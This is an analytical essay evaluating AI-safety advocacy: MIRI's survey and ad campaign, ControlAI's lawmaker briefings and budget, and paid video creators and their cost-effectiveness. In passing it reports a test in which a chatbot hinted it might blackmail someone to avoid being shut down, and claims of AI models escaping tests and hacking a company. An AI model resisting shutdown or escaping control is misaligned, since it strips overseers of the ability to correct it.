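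People may also have answered to please the speaker, who they knew wanted them to be worried and cared about the question. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and point out that anonymity reduces it. They also argue that the changes look like real changes of belief, because people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. But the correlation was modest (0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match), and someone trying to please the speaker might well claim more confidence too.

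Finally, the second survey came minutes after the event and nobody followed up later, so we don't know how long the effect lasted. The survey also had no questions about whether participants would write to a representative or change their vote, the steps on which MIRI's plan depends. A follow-up three months later about what participants had done would have been cheap, though it would have needed a way to contact people who had answered anonymously.

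### "Do Not Accept"

MIRI's advertising campaign, which it made with the creative agency Don't Panic, has to get its point across much faster than the hour-long talk. The campaign's idea is that AI companies have signed everybody up to something without asking, just as people accept terms and conditions they haven't read. Bourgon said he wanted people to "see what they're being signed up for" and say no.

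The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, opens with the film and then sets out mock terms. The visitor accepts that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, that the companies don't understand how these systems work, that the companies keep breaking their safety promises, that this "will very likely kill everyone", and that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. The reply "You don't have to accept this" appears under each term. The site cites news reports and other evidence for the terms, including the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and a POLITICO poll. It ends by asking visitors to tell the AI companies that they do not accept, by giving a name and an email address. A counter shows how many have done so.

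A user of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, gave the campaign a poor review on 10 November 2026. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) cites a trade article saying that MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to put up outdoor adverts in New York. The cost of these placements is not public. For scale, MIRI's middle projection for all its outreach spending in 2026 was $3.2 million, mostly for staff, but MIRI made it almost a year before the campaign and warned that the figures were very uncertain.

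rcc's main complaint is that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. Some viewers, rcc suspects, will confuse it with the "Super Intelligence" that Donald Trump has taken to calling AI in general. The film also declares that superintelligence threatens everything we love without giving a reason. Everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so images that make people feel this don't change any minds. What viewers lack is the link between AI and extinction, and they have to visit the website to find it. rcc compares this to an advert which announced that scientists were trying to kill you and gave a web address for more information.

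Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from *The Terminator*. He thought AI safety had enough material for people who enjoy arguments, but that many others respond better to an emotional appeal followed by an explanation. He also found the word "superintelligence" fairly self-explanatory. Another commenter, Seth Herd, preferred almost any advert to none, because a danger nobody pays to advertise looks like one few people care about. rcc agreed that emotion was a good place to start, but said it has to attach to something. They wrote that most people's picture of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about made-up facts, which makes *The Terminator* seem remote.

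The criticism is stronger against the film than against the website, which includes MIRI's point that engineers grow AI systems and compares the process to animal breeding. But to support the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone, the site cites the Center for AI Safety's statement and some of its best-known signatories before it gives reasons. The statement does not say that extinction is very likely, and several of its signatories would deny that it is. A visitor who trusts them could think that they share MIRI's estimate.

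MIRI was already debating whether to bring emotion into its messages before it made the film, according to *Communications in Hard Mode*, a post by one of its writers. The writer concedes that readers tend to think nobody can be impartial about something they have feelings about, but suspects that a warning meant to make the world act will need emotion anyway.

A fairly simple experiment could test the disagreement between rcc and Biddulph. Researchers would show the film to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated advert to another, then ask both groups what superintelligence is, why it might be dangerous and how worried they are. If rcc is right, the film's viewers would be no better than the other group at explaining the danger and wouldn't be much more worried about AI. Even if they were no better at explaining it, Biddulph could still be right if they were more likely to go on to read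 the explanation. The number of signatures can't settle the disagreement, because it includes people who were already convinced as well as people the film persuaded. But the form also records each signer's town, so MIRI could at least check whether signatures rose more in New York than in similar cities without the adverts.

### Blunt and cautious advocates

The quarrel about one advert reflects an older one about how to talk about AI at all. Many people who work on AI safety believe the danger is real but far less certain than MIRI thinks. They might put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30 per cent, and they see risks in delay too. They favour gradual measures: keeping the companies honest and transparent, helping the more responsible ones stay competitive, and studying how AI systems come to have goals. They expect public support for necessary action to grow once the danger is closer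 and easier to understand. MIRI considers gradual measures hopelessly weak for the threat it describes. It also doubts that a warning clear enough to settle the matter will come in time, so it wants a ban now.

Both camps say what they believe, and both expect their own way of saying it to win more support. The incrementalists predict that moderate language will keep them on good terms with academics, companies and officials who would stop listening to anyone who sounded extreme. MIRI believes the public is tired of hedged statements and would turn against the AI race if someone put the case plainly. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI accepted that speaking this way might get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but counted on a lasting reputation for being straightforward.

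Events since then count against the strongest version of the cautious prediction, because legislators in two countries invited MIRI's staff to speak even after it published a book with a very blunt title. But those legislators were willing to listen, and there would be no record of officials who quietly decided never to contact MIRI. The open letters are better support for the cautious side. More than a thousand AI company employees signed a text that left out extinction, and many of them would surely have refused to sign MIRI's version. The two approaches may suit different audiences, since engineers who sign a letter have to consider their employers, unlike people browsing in a bookshop.

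The Harvard survey can't separate the two predictions, because everyone there heard the blunt message. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to see MIRI's case, a moderate one, or neither. It would have to vary the estimate of the risk separately from the remedy, since a reader might accept that extinction is likely and still oppose a ban, or the reverse. Because the incrementalists' prediction is largely about trust, the researchers should ask not only how worried participants felt but also whether they found the speaker credible and would listen to him again. They should then check some weeks later whether participants had taken any action.

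Even that would miss the effect each camp has on the other. MIRI's demands might help the incrementalists by making transparency rules look like a sensible compromise, even though the incrementalists dislike MIRI's bluntness. Or a legislator who hears one prediction of certain doom might dismiss everyone who worries about AI as a crank. An experiment could test this by having one group read MIRI's case before a moderate proposal and another read only the proposal, then comparing how much each group liked the proposal. Legislators are too few and too busy for most experiments. We would learn more from interviewing them about whom they had stopped meeting, and why, than from a list of their meetings.

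If one style turned out to persuade more people, most advocates could not honestly switch to it. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent would misrepresent their beliefs by telling the public that everyone will die, as would Soares by calling the danger a mere possibility. The finding would be more useful to donors, who can choose which advocates to fund.

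## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers and messages from constituents

ControlAI argues its case nearly as bluntly as MIRI does, but directly to legislators. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed hundreds of them on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and tens of thousands of its supporters have written to their representatives. The group counts almost everything it does, so its work is easier to examine than MIRI's book.

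### From awareness to a ban

Miotti and colleagues set out the reasoning in their spring 2026 plan for donors. They work backwards from the result they want, an international ban. A non-profit can't negotiate or enforce a treaty, so a coalition of powerful countries has to want one badly enough to make sacrifices for it. Each country's ministers, diplomats and security officials would negotiate it. Miotti and colleagues think such people rarely take a bold position on their own. They respond to what they hear from colleagues, advisers, family and the news, and to pressure from legislators, polls and the next election. If they get the same message from enough of these sources, a ban could become one of their government's top priorities.

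On this view, the main thing missing is awareness. ControlAI's staff say that nobody had plainly explained the danger to most of the lawmakers they meet, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker over. Awareness has to be widespread because a government will ignore a demand from one small faction. It also has to be about extinction, since officials with vaguer worries would settle for something weaker than a ban.

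ControlAI ran three campaigns in its first year, including one against deepfakes, but has campaigned only on extinction since the end of 2024. Miotti and colleagues cite the environmental movement as a warning. They think it took on so many other causes that it came to oppose nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

If lack of awareness is the bottleneck, people who learn of the danger should begin to act on it. PauseAI's complaint that broad public support has not produced a pause seems to count against this. ControlAI could answer that a general wish to slow AI down is the kind of vague worry it considers useless. That answer would be more convincing if lawmakers who had heard the argument about extinction behaved differently from those who hadn't. ControlAI hopes its figures show such a difference.

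### A sales funnel for politicians

ControlAI treats lawmakers much as a company treats potential customers in a sales funnel, where managers track the share of people who continue at each step to see where they lose customers. Its staff write to lawmakers without an introduction, brief those who agree to meet, and then ask each one to sign a short public statement. They then encourage supporters to speak publicly about extinction or superintelligence and to press for debates and amendments.

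Miotti and colleagues contrast this with "artisanal" campaigning, which depends on exceptional people. They point out that MIRI can't publish a successful book every week, but a new graduate can take charge of a metric and try to "make it go up".

Miotti (2026) published the results for December 2024 to January 2026. Later figures appear in the plan for donors and on ControlAI's website as of August 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, assesses the British work from outside ControlAI and compares it with eight other campaigns. The two declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and because ControlAI commented on their draft. All the figures below come from ControlAI.

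| What ControlAI counts | By January 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers briefed, all countries | over 200 | 279 (March), over 400 (August) |
| British lawmakers supporting the statement | over 110 | 120 (spring), 125 (5 May), "125+" (August) |
| Share of briefed British lawmakers who become supporters | about half | 48.5% (May) |
| Public declarations by British lawmakers after a briefing | not given | 21 (spring) |
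| House of Lords debates | 2 | 2 (May) |
| Canadian lawmakers briefed | not given | 89 (spring), 100 (May) |
| Canadian lawmakers supporting the campaign | not given | over 30 (August) |
| Messages from constituents, mostly American | over 160,000 | over 200,000 (spring) |

Much of the recent growth came from outside Britain. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. According to Miotti and colleagues, he held more meetings with representatives in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate in the country. They credit this work with leading to several parliamentary hearings on AI risks. Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified at these hearings, so anyone adding up the two groups' achievements should count his testimony only once.

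Progress has been slower in the United States, whose participation would matter most to a treaty. By the spring, ControlAI's staff had personally briefed 18 of the 535 members of Congress and met with more than 90 congressional offices. By June, ControlAI reported over 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff", a figure that doesn't separate members from staff. Miotti wrote in September that the group had shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. ControlAI gives totals for British and Canadian supporters on its website, but not for American ones.

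### Who agrees to a meeting

Half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefs become supporters. lgonza and the co-author explain that this rate leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began. This is fair, since the briefing can't have persuaded someone who had already signed.

ControlAI's staff held just over 160 meetings to collect their 125 British signatures. If 48.5 per cent of the people at those meetings signed as a result, the meetings produced at most about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come from people who signed by email or on arrival and did not need a briefing.

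The lawmakers who accepted a meeting weren't typical either. ControlAI says it wrote to all British lawmakers. The two houses at Westminster and the three devolved legislatures have more than 1,600 members between them, so about one in ten agreed to a briefing. Those who agreed were probably more open to the idea of extinction from AI than those who did not reply, so the conversion rate is weak evidence of how the others would respond.

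ControlAI's plan relies on repeating its British success on a larger scale. The number of British supporters rose by about eight a month until May 2026, then barely changed before late August. The most willing lawmakers may already have signed, or ControlAI may have turned its attention to other countries and to the bill it was drafting.

### What a signature costs

The statement that British lawmakers sign has three short paragraphs. In the first, the signatories report that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the second, they praise specialised AI and say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the United Kingdom to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

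A lawmaker can sign the statement without believing that AI might kill everyone, because the only sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. The statement does not mention a ban. Signatories ask the government to keep a promise, which is not a very rebellious request for its own supporters to make. lgonza and the co-author class the statement as a "high" commitment, even though they define that as something like publicly backing a specific piece of legislation and the statement names none.

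ControlAI asks for more in Canada, where its statement calls on the country to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI had briefed 100 Canadian lawmakers by May and had more than 30 supporters in August, so the ratio of supporters to briefed lawmakers looks closer to a third than a half. That would fit the idea that a bigger request gets fewer signatures, but the two counts are from different dates, and some of the lawmakers may have been briefed before the Canadian statement existed.

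In September, more than 70 members of both houses of the British Parliament asked the prime minister to back a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). If most of the 70 had already signed ControlAI's statement, then a signature that commits a lawmaker to little can lead to one that commits them to more. Anyone with both lists of names could quickly check whether they had.

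### Hitting the target

Miotti and colleagues argue that clear numbers protect a campaign from self-deception, because an employee who has to raise a well-defined count is in "no danger" of fooling herself about her progress. She will know whether the count has gone up, but she can still be wrong about whether it matters.

ControlAI's total counts a member of the Welsh parliament the same as a former minister. Of the 125 supporters in May, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, which have no power over treaties. About half of the other 93, who sat at Westminster, were in the House of Lords, whose members are unelected. There may be good reasons to brief all of these people, and peers held the two debates. But an employee whose job is to increase the total has an incentive to approach whoever is easiest to sign up.

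When the plan appeared on LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a commenter asked how ControlAI guards against this. ControlAI answered that signatures were still very valuable, and that it had changed its goals before when a better measure became available. One such measure is the count of public declarations, which includes only speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker, after a personal briefing, explicitly mentions extinction from AI or the prevention of superintelligence.

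There were 21 such declarations in the spring, when the campaign had 120 British supporters, so at most about one supporter in six had spoken up. Those who did may have planned to anyway, since the rule requires only that the speech came after the briefing. Still, a declaration is better evidence of conviction than a name on a list, because a politician who talks about human extinction in parliament risks ridicule.

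Miotti and colleagues think the executive branch will decide whether to pursue a ban, but it is harder to reach, and ControlAI has mostly met ordinary members of parliament and peers. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and companies or other supporters of the industry, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office and says it will now do more to reach the executive. Until then, its plan depends on legislators passing its message to the executive.

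### Faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and cheapest in recent British political history. About three people did the work, they had no contacts in parliament when they started, and few politicians had heard of the issue. The comparison campaigns mostly dealt with familiar subjects such as climate change and membership of the European Union.

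ControlAI gained 125 supporters in Parliament in sixteen months, or about 94 a year. That is roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that gained 246 in five and a half years. But only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, compared with 192 of Zero Hour's, so both campaigns averaged about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a single year, with the help of sympathetic newspapers and polls that already showed majority support.

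ControlAI's result remains impressive for three people with an unfamiliar cause, but it concerns recruitment, which is an early step. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another of the eight, got 412 members of the Commons to sign a parliamentary motion, an even easier commitment than ControlAI's. That campaign had well over a hundred staff, and around 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. The Climate Change Act followed three and a half years after the launch. This suggests that easy commitments can be part of a successful campaign, but the other signs of public support make it hard to know how much the signatures contributed.

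### Letting chance fill the diary

To measure the effect of its briefings, ControlAI could invite a randomly chosen half of a country's lawmakers now and the rest in six months, then compare what the two halves do in the meantime. But if only one in ten accepts, an effect of 20 percentage points on those who attend would shrink to 2 points when averaged over everyone invited, which would be very hard to detect.

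Drawing lots after lawmakers have agreed to meet would work better. Suppose 160 accept, and a draw gives 80 of them appointments this month and the other 80 appointments in the summer. Both groups were willing to come, so willingness can't explain a difference between them. Before the summer meetings begin, a researcher who doesn't know who is in which group searches the parliamentary record for speeches and questions about superintelligence. If 13 lawmakers in the early group raised the subject and only 2 in the late group did, that would be fairly strong evidence that the briefings work. If the numbers were 13 and 11, most of the 13 would probably have spoken anyway.

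The test would take little extra effort, because three people can't brief everyone at once and some lawmakers have to wait anyway. Briefed lawmakers might talk to colleagues who were still waiting, which would make the effect of the briefings look smaller than it is.

### Messages from constituents

By January 2026, over 30,000 people had used ControlAI's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five per person. The number of people is the more useful figure because one person can send several messages. For example, an American who writes twice to both senators and their representative sends six.

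ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received "thousands of messages from people like you". According to lgonza and the co-author, British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, but these led directly to only perhaps 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and at most 8 per cent of the British supporters. The emails cost ControlAI very little, and they may have had other effects, such as making a lawmaker more willing to accept a meeting.

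Researchers have used randomized experiments to test the effect of constituents' messages to legislators on other issues. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) studied an email campaign for a bill on smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, which made them roughly 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than legislators who weren't emailed. *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Bergan and Richard Cole, describes a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls about a bill against bullying in schools raised support by about 12 percentage points.

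These experiments are valuable because they measured votes, and because random assignment rules out that people had written to politicians who already agreed with them. But the estimates are imprecise. Michigan's legislature has 148 seats, so even if every member had taken part, in two equal groups, a difference of 12 points would be about nine votes.

There are several reasons to expect smaller effects for ControlAI. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,500 people and may know some of those who write, while a member of the US House represents more than 750,000 and has staff to sort the mail. The bills in both experiments were also modest measures that legislators were about to vote on. Constituents who write about superintelligence are asking a lawmaker to take up an unfamiliar issue with large economic consequences, and there was no bill for a ban to vote on while the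 first 160,000 messages were being sent. Bergan's results suggest that constituents can sway a legislator who is undecided about a specific vote, but they don't show that constituents can get a new subject onto the agenda.

ControlAI could run a similar experiment. It could advertise its messaging tool in randomly chosen districts, leave comparable districts alone, and check whether representatives from the first group are more likely to sponsor or support a bill.

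### What $50 million would buy

Miotti and colleagues think ControlAI needs about $50 million a year to have a real chance of getting a ban, though they say the right figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. The money would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. It would also pay for operations the size of the British one in every other G7 country. About $16 million would go to advertising.

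Miotti and colleagues also hope to increase the number of active supporters from 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million in a year. When ControlAI now asks its subscribers to contact a lawmaker, about 2 per cent do so, or 3,600 people. Miotti and colleagues assume that this rate would not fall tenfold as the list grew. At the current rate, 2 million subscribers would produce 40,000 responses to each request, but a tenfold fall would reduce that to 4,000, barely more than today. The rate will probably fall somewhat, because people who join in response to mass advertising are likely to be less committed than those who found ControlAI early.

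#### The advertising sum

Miotti and colleagues expect their advertising to produce about 2 billion impressions a year in the United States, up from about 200 million now. At the average YouTube price they quote, $9 per thousand impressions, $16 million would buy about 1.8 billion. The estimate is loose because prices range from $3 to $23, so the same money could buy anywhere from 700 million to 5.3 billion.

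Miotti and colleagues also estimate that the average person has to see each key message 7 to 10 times, "at the bare minimum", to remember it. This is a marketing rule of thumb with some academic research behind it. The budget would buy 2 billion impressions, or between 7 and 8 for each of roughly 270 million American adults if spread evenly, which is just about enough to teach everyone one message. But they want people to remember at least two, that AI poses a risk of extinction and that the remedy is to prohibit superintelligence. With a separate advert for each, every adult would need 14 to 20 impressions, or 3.8 to 5.4 billion in total. A single advert that made both points could halve this, if viewers took in both.

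ControlAI intends to concentrate its adverts on some adults rather than spread them evenly. Miotti and colleagues use a cautious figure of 800 million impressions, or only about three per adult, and suggest showing the adverts about 30 times each to 10 per cent of adults, or 60 times each to 5 per cent. Either option would comfortably meet their own standard for two messages. With the full 2 billion, they could give 14 to 20 impressions each to between 100 and 140 million people, or very roughly half of all adults. In practice they would reach fewer, because advertising platforms can't stop at exactly the right number for each viewer and many people skip adverts or look away.

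The sum would therefore be enough to reach a sizeable minority of Americans. It is harder to reconcile with the theory of change, which requires awareness to be pervasive and officials to hear the same concern from all sides. Miotti and colleagues aim for that only with a budget of $500 million or more, which they are confident would make every American at least somewhat aware of the issue.

#### Where the odds come from

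Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year and 30 per cent with $500 million. They admit they reached these figures "mostly by gut feeling", with six barriers in mind. ControlAI would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast. Its estimates, such as the price of an impression, would have to hold at the low end. It would have to show that its approach worked at that scale and keep raising money. The issue would have to become one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments would have to act on a correct understanding of the danger. Finally, the United States and China would have to join a ban, or the countries behind it would have to be strong enough to deter everyone else.

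Two of the three writers made their guesses separately and got similar answers, one of them explained on LessWrong. He had started by estimating the probability that ControlAI would get past each barrier, assuming it had got past the earlier ones. He stopped because multiplying many such numbers can make almost anything look unlikely. He went with his instinct instead, though the exercise had lowered his guess a little.

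The multiplication is still a useful check, though his worry is reasonable. To have a 10 per cent chance of clearing all six barriers, ControlAI would need about a 68 per cent chance at each. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each of the first five, its chance of clearing all five would be 33 per cent, so it would need about a 30 per cent chance at the last, an effective treaty. A reader who thought 5 per cent was more realistic for the treaty, even with the public and several governments on side, would put the overall chance below 2 per cent.

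Commenters objected that a precise probability in the title led readers to expect an argument for it. One wrote that nothing in the text explained why the larger budget gave 30 per cent "rather than 3% or 0.3%". Another asked for a record of past forecasts, such as annual reports in which ControlAI had accurately predicted its costs and results. Others replied that people on LessWrong routinely use rough probabilities to express their confidence. ControlAI changed the title. Two people with the same employer and the same information are likely to make the same mistakes, so the agreement between their guesses is little extra evidence.

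The plan also doesn't estimate the chance of a ban without the money. If rogue AI incidents and other campaigners would already give a ban a 7 per cent chance, spending $50 million a year would add only 3 percentage points to reach 10 per cent. Even one point might be well worth the money to donors who believe that superintelligence will otherwise kill everyone. But they would still need an estimate of the increase to choose between ControlAI and other groups.

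### A lack of information or a conflict of interests

Miotti and colleagues believe they can succeed with less money than most political campaigns because almost nobody wants to die. Fights over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other. They argue that a danger that would kill rich and poor alike should divide people much less.

One commenter on LessWrong thought that briefing politicians mistakes a conflict of interests for a lack of information. The founders of OpenAI had heard the warnings about dangerous AI, and they responded by building it. The commenter argued that politicians seek power, so a politician who learns that AI could be a superweapon will want it first. On this view, briefing governments could start an arms race, and a movement against AI would have to rely on public support and be ready to overrule most people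 in power.

ControlAI replied that Sam Altman was an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei an AI researcher, and that both had carried on with what they already did. It argued that governments differ because many people share each decision, which should favour caution. It added that a superintelligence nobody can control would not give anyone power, so a politician who understood the danger would have no reason to want one. The commenter was not persuaded. Another participant said politics had worked reasonably well for limiting atomic weapons, and someone else replied that it had also worked very well for creating them.

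ControlAI's reply is sound for lawmakers who accept the whole argument, but the risk lies with those who accept only half of it. A lawmaker who comes away from a briefing believing that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but not that it would be uncontrollable, has a reason to race to build it. AI companies have an interest in encouraging that belief, and the record of ministerial meetings suggests that they have plenty of opportunity to do so.

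ControlAI's present measures would not detect whether a briefing had left a lawmaker eager to beat China to superintelligence. ControlAI would count that lawmaker as briefed but not as a supporter, the same as one who was bored. To find out, its staff could ask everyone they have briefed, some months later, whether their country should try to build superintelligence before its rivals do.

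## Video creators and the price of attention

A campaign can seek public attention by buying adverts or by paying people who already have an audience. ControlAI hopes to buy adverts on a large scale, and it has already paid video creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to a Washington Post report of April 2026 that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

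SciShow's regular viewers would probably have watched whatever episode came out that day, but a sponsor pays for access to those viewers. It is less clear what a campaign gains when one of them watches.

### The turn to creators

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to get elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Many of the people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The wider public paid less attention. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships.

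Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he came to think there was plenty of such research but too few people to explain it. Discontent with AI companies was also growing in both American parties, which gave campaigners a more receptive audience.

Some creators run their own channels on the subject. Drew Spartz's channel, Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos described a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to keep itself running. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. If changing one word can make that much difference, campaigns that pay for views should expect creators to choose alarming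 titles.

Other creators mostly cover different topics and take money for an occasional video about AI. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video and social media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Sponsored creators don't have to share the sponsor's fears. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, for example, said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His openness about his doubts may make the sponsored episode more believable, but it also exposes viewers to those doubts.

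Opponents think this publicity works. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of the technology. He has launched his own political fund, so he has some reason to make the other side sound powerful.

### A month in Berkeley

Campaigners also train creators. The Frame Fellowship took on about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their output to be about AI's effects on society. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a later programme, held in July 2026, in which nearly 60 people, many of them new to making videos, lived rent-free at a conference centre in Berkeley for a month. MIRI paid part of the cost. Each participant had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and the organisers sent home anyone who missed the midnight deadline.

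The videos did not have to be about AI. The organisers tried hard to convince participants of this, because they thought creators who felt obliged to talk about extinction would sound like everyone else in AI safety. One mentor, the video essayist CJ the X, had told people at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys".

The organisers hoped the participants would build audiences that trusted them, and that some would become famous enough to be useful later. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said one organiser, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan. If nobody had dropped out, the group would have posted more than 1,700 videos in the month. The number of participants who still had an audience a year later, and the number of those who agreed to help when MIRI asked, would be better measures of whether this plan worked than the videos' view counts, which would be weak evidence.

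### Team Human

Team Human, which Spartz founded with Mario Joos and Oliver Gilpin, launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. It began with creators who were already famous. They asked their followers to sign a two-sentence statement that warns that AI is advancing too fast for people to control and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* sums up its demand as "slow down AI". It proposes that governments track advanced chips, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and set up an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. It also endorses the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition on superintelligence, a stronger demand than the one in the statement that people sign.

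The participating creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, and Mark Rober alone has 83 million. But Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) notes that this is not a count of unique people or signatures, and that subscribers don't automatically agree with the creators they follow. Someone who subscribes to five of the channels is counted five times. The Center for AI Safety gave no number of signatures when it announced the campaign's launch in a press release on 8 October. It has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn.

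Team Human says it did not pay creators to sign. The Center for AI Safety does sponsor some videos about AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored. The creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and worried about critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. A coalition this broad can collect more signatures, but a lawmaker who receives them won't know how many signers fear a rogue superintelligence. ControlAI avoids broad coalitions partly for this reason.

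The form asks for a postal code so the campaign can send each signature to the signer's representative. Signature totals by district would be more useful than the subscriber count if Team Human published them, because members of Congress care mainly about their own voters.

### Minutes per dollar

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to estimate the price of this kind of attention. Marcus Abramovitch allocates grants through Manifund, a funding platform, and Austin Chen works there. Manifund had already funded AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for creators, so they had a stake in the result. The subtitle, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, refers to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that readers can change the assumptions.

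Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

**Views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

Dividing the result by what the videos cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

The first three factors give the time people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own data when they sent it. Otherwise he took the views and lengths from YouTube and assumed people watched 33 per cent of each video on average. He counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at the salary the creator could have earned, because otherwise creators could improve their results by not paying themselves. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the costs. He estimated that the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 over two years, but it earned $500,000, so he counted only $250,000 as its cost.

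Qa is audience quality. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and someone with more money, talent or influence scores more. An audience of only the American president might score a billion, but Abramovitch expected most scores to fall around 1 to 10. He and Chen considered using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American about 7. Every channel received at least 2, because its viewers have internet access and spare time. Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, received 12.

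Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The average Miles video scores 1 by definition. Another video scores 0.25 if Abramovitch would trade four minutes of it for one minute of an average Miles video. No other channel scored above 0.5.

Qm measures how closely the message matches the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5 and one calling for AI to be built as fast as possible at −1. Jerry Kaplan, who thinks the warnings about superintelligence are misguided, would presumably give most of these channels a negative score, so the channel rated most cost-effective would, by his values, do the most harm per dollar.

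Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar would buy about 10 ordinary viewer-minutes if a campaign paid people the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 if it promoted existing videos on YouTube or bought a Super Bowl advert. Tripling the Super Bowl figure for its mostly American audience raises it to 24. The figure for the channels includes all three quality scores, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven, but the figures for the alternatives leave out production costs.

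Spartz's channel, then called AI Species, and *The Cognitive Revolution* were among the best performers. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views but came only eighth. Michael Dickens, a reader, used the same data to rank the channels without the quality scores. He calculated views per dollar, then combined views and viewer-minutes into one score, where 1 is roughly average.

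| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

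Trazzi's clips come first by a wide margin if every view counts equally, but fifth once viewing time counts too, because they are short.

### How much depends on judgement

Another reader asked how the method would apply to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute fiction film about superintelligence. Its 507,000 views come to about 4.56 million viewer-minutes if the average viewer watched a third of it (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). The reader used the film's $20,000 prize money in place of its unknown cost, which gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any quality scores are applied. If the true cost, including Shepherd's time, was $40,000, the figure falls to 114.

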